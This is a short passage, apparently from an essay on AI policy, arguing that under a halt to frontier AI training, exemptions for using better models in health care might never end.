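Most health ministers would reject that exchange and ask for an exemption until a permitted model was as good, much as American agencies could ask to keep DeepSeek for mission-critical work. Under a halt to frontier training, the exemption might never end, because permitted models might never become as good.
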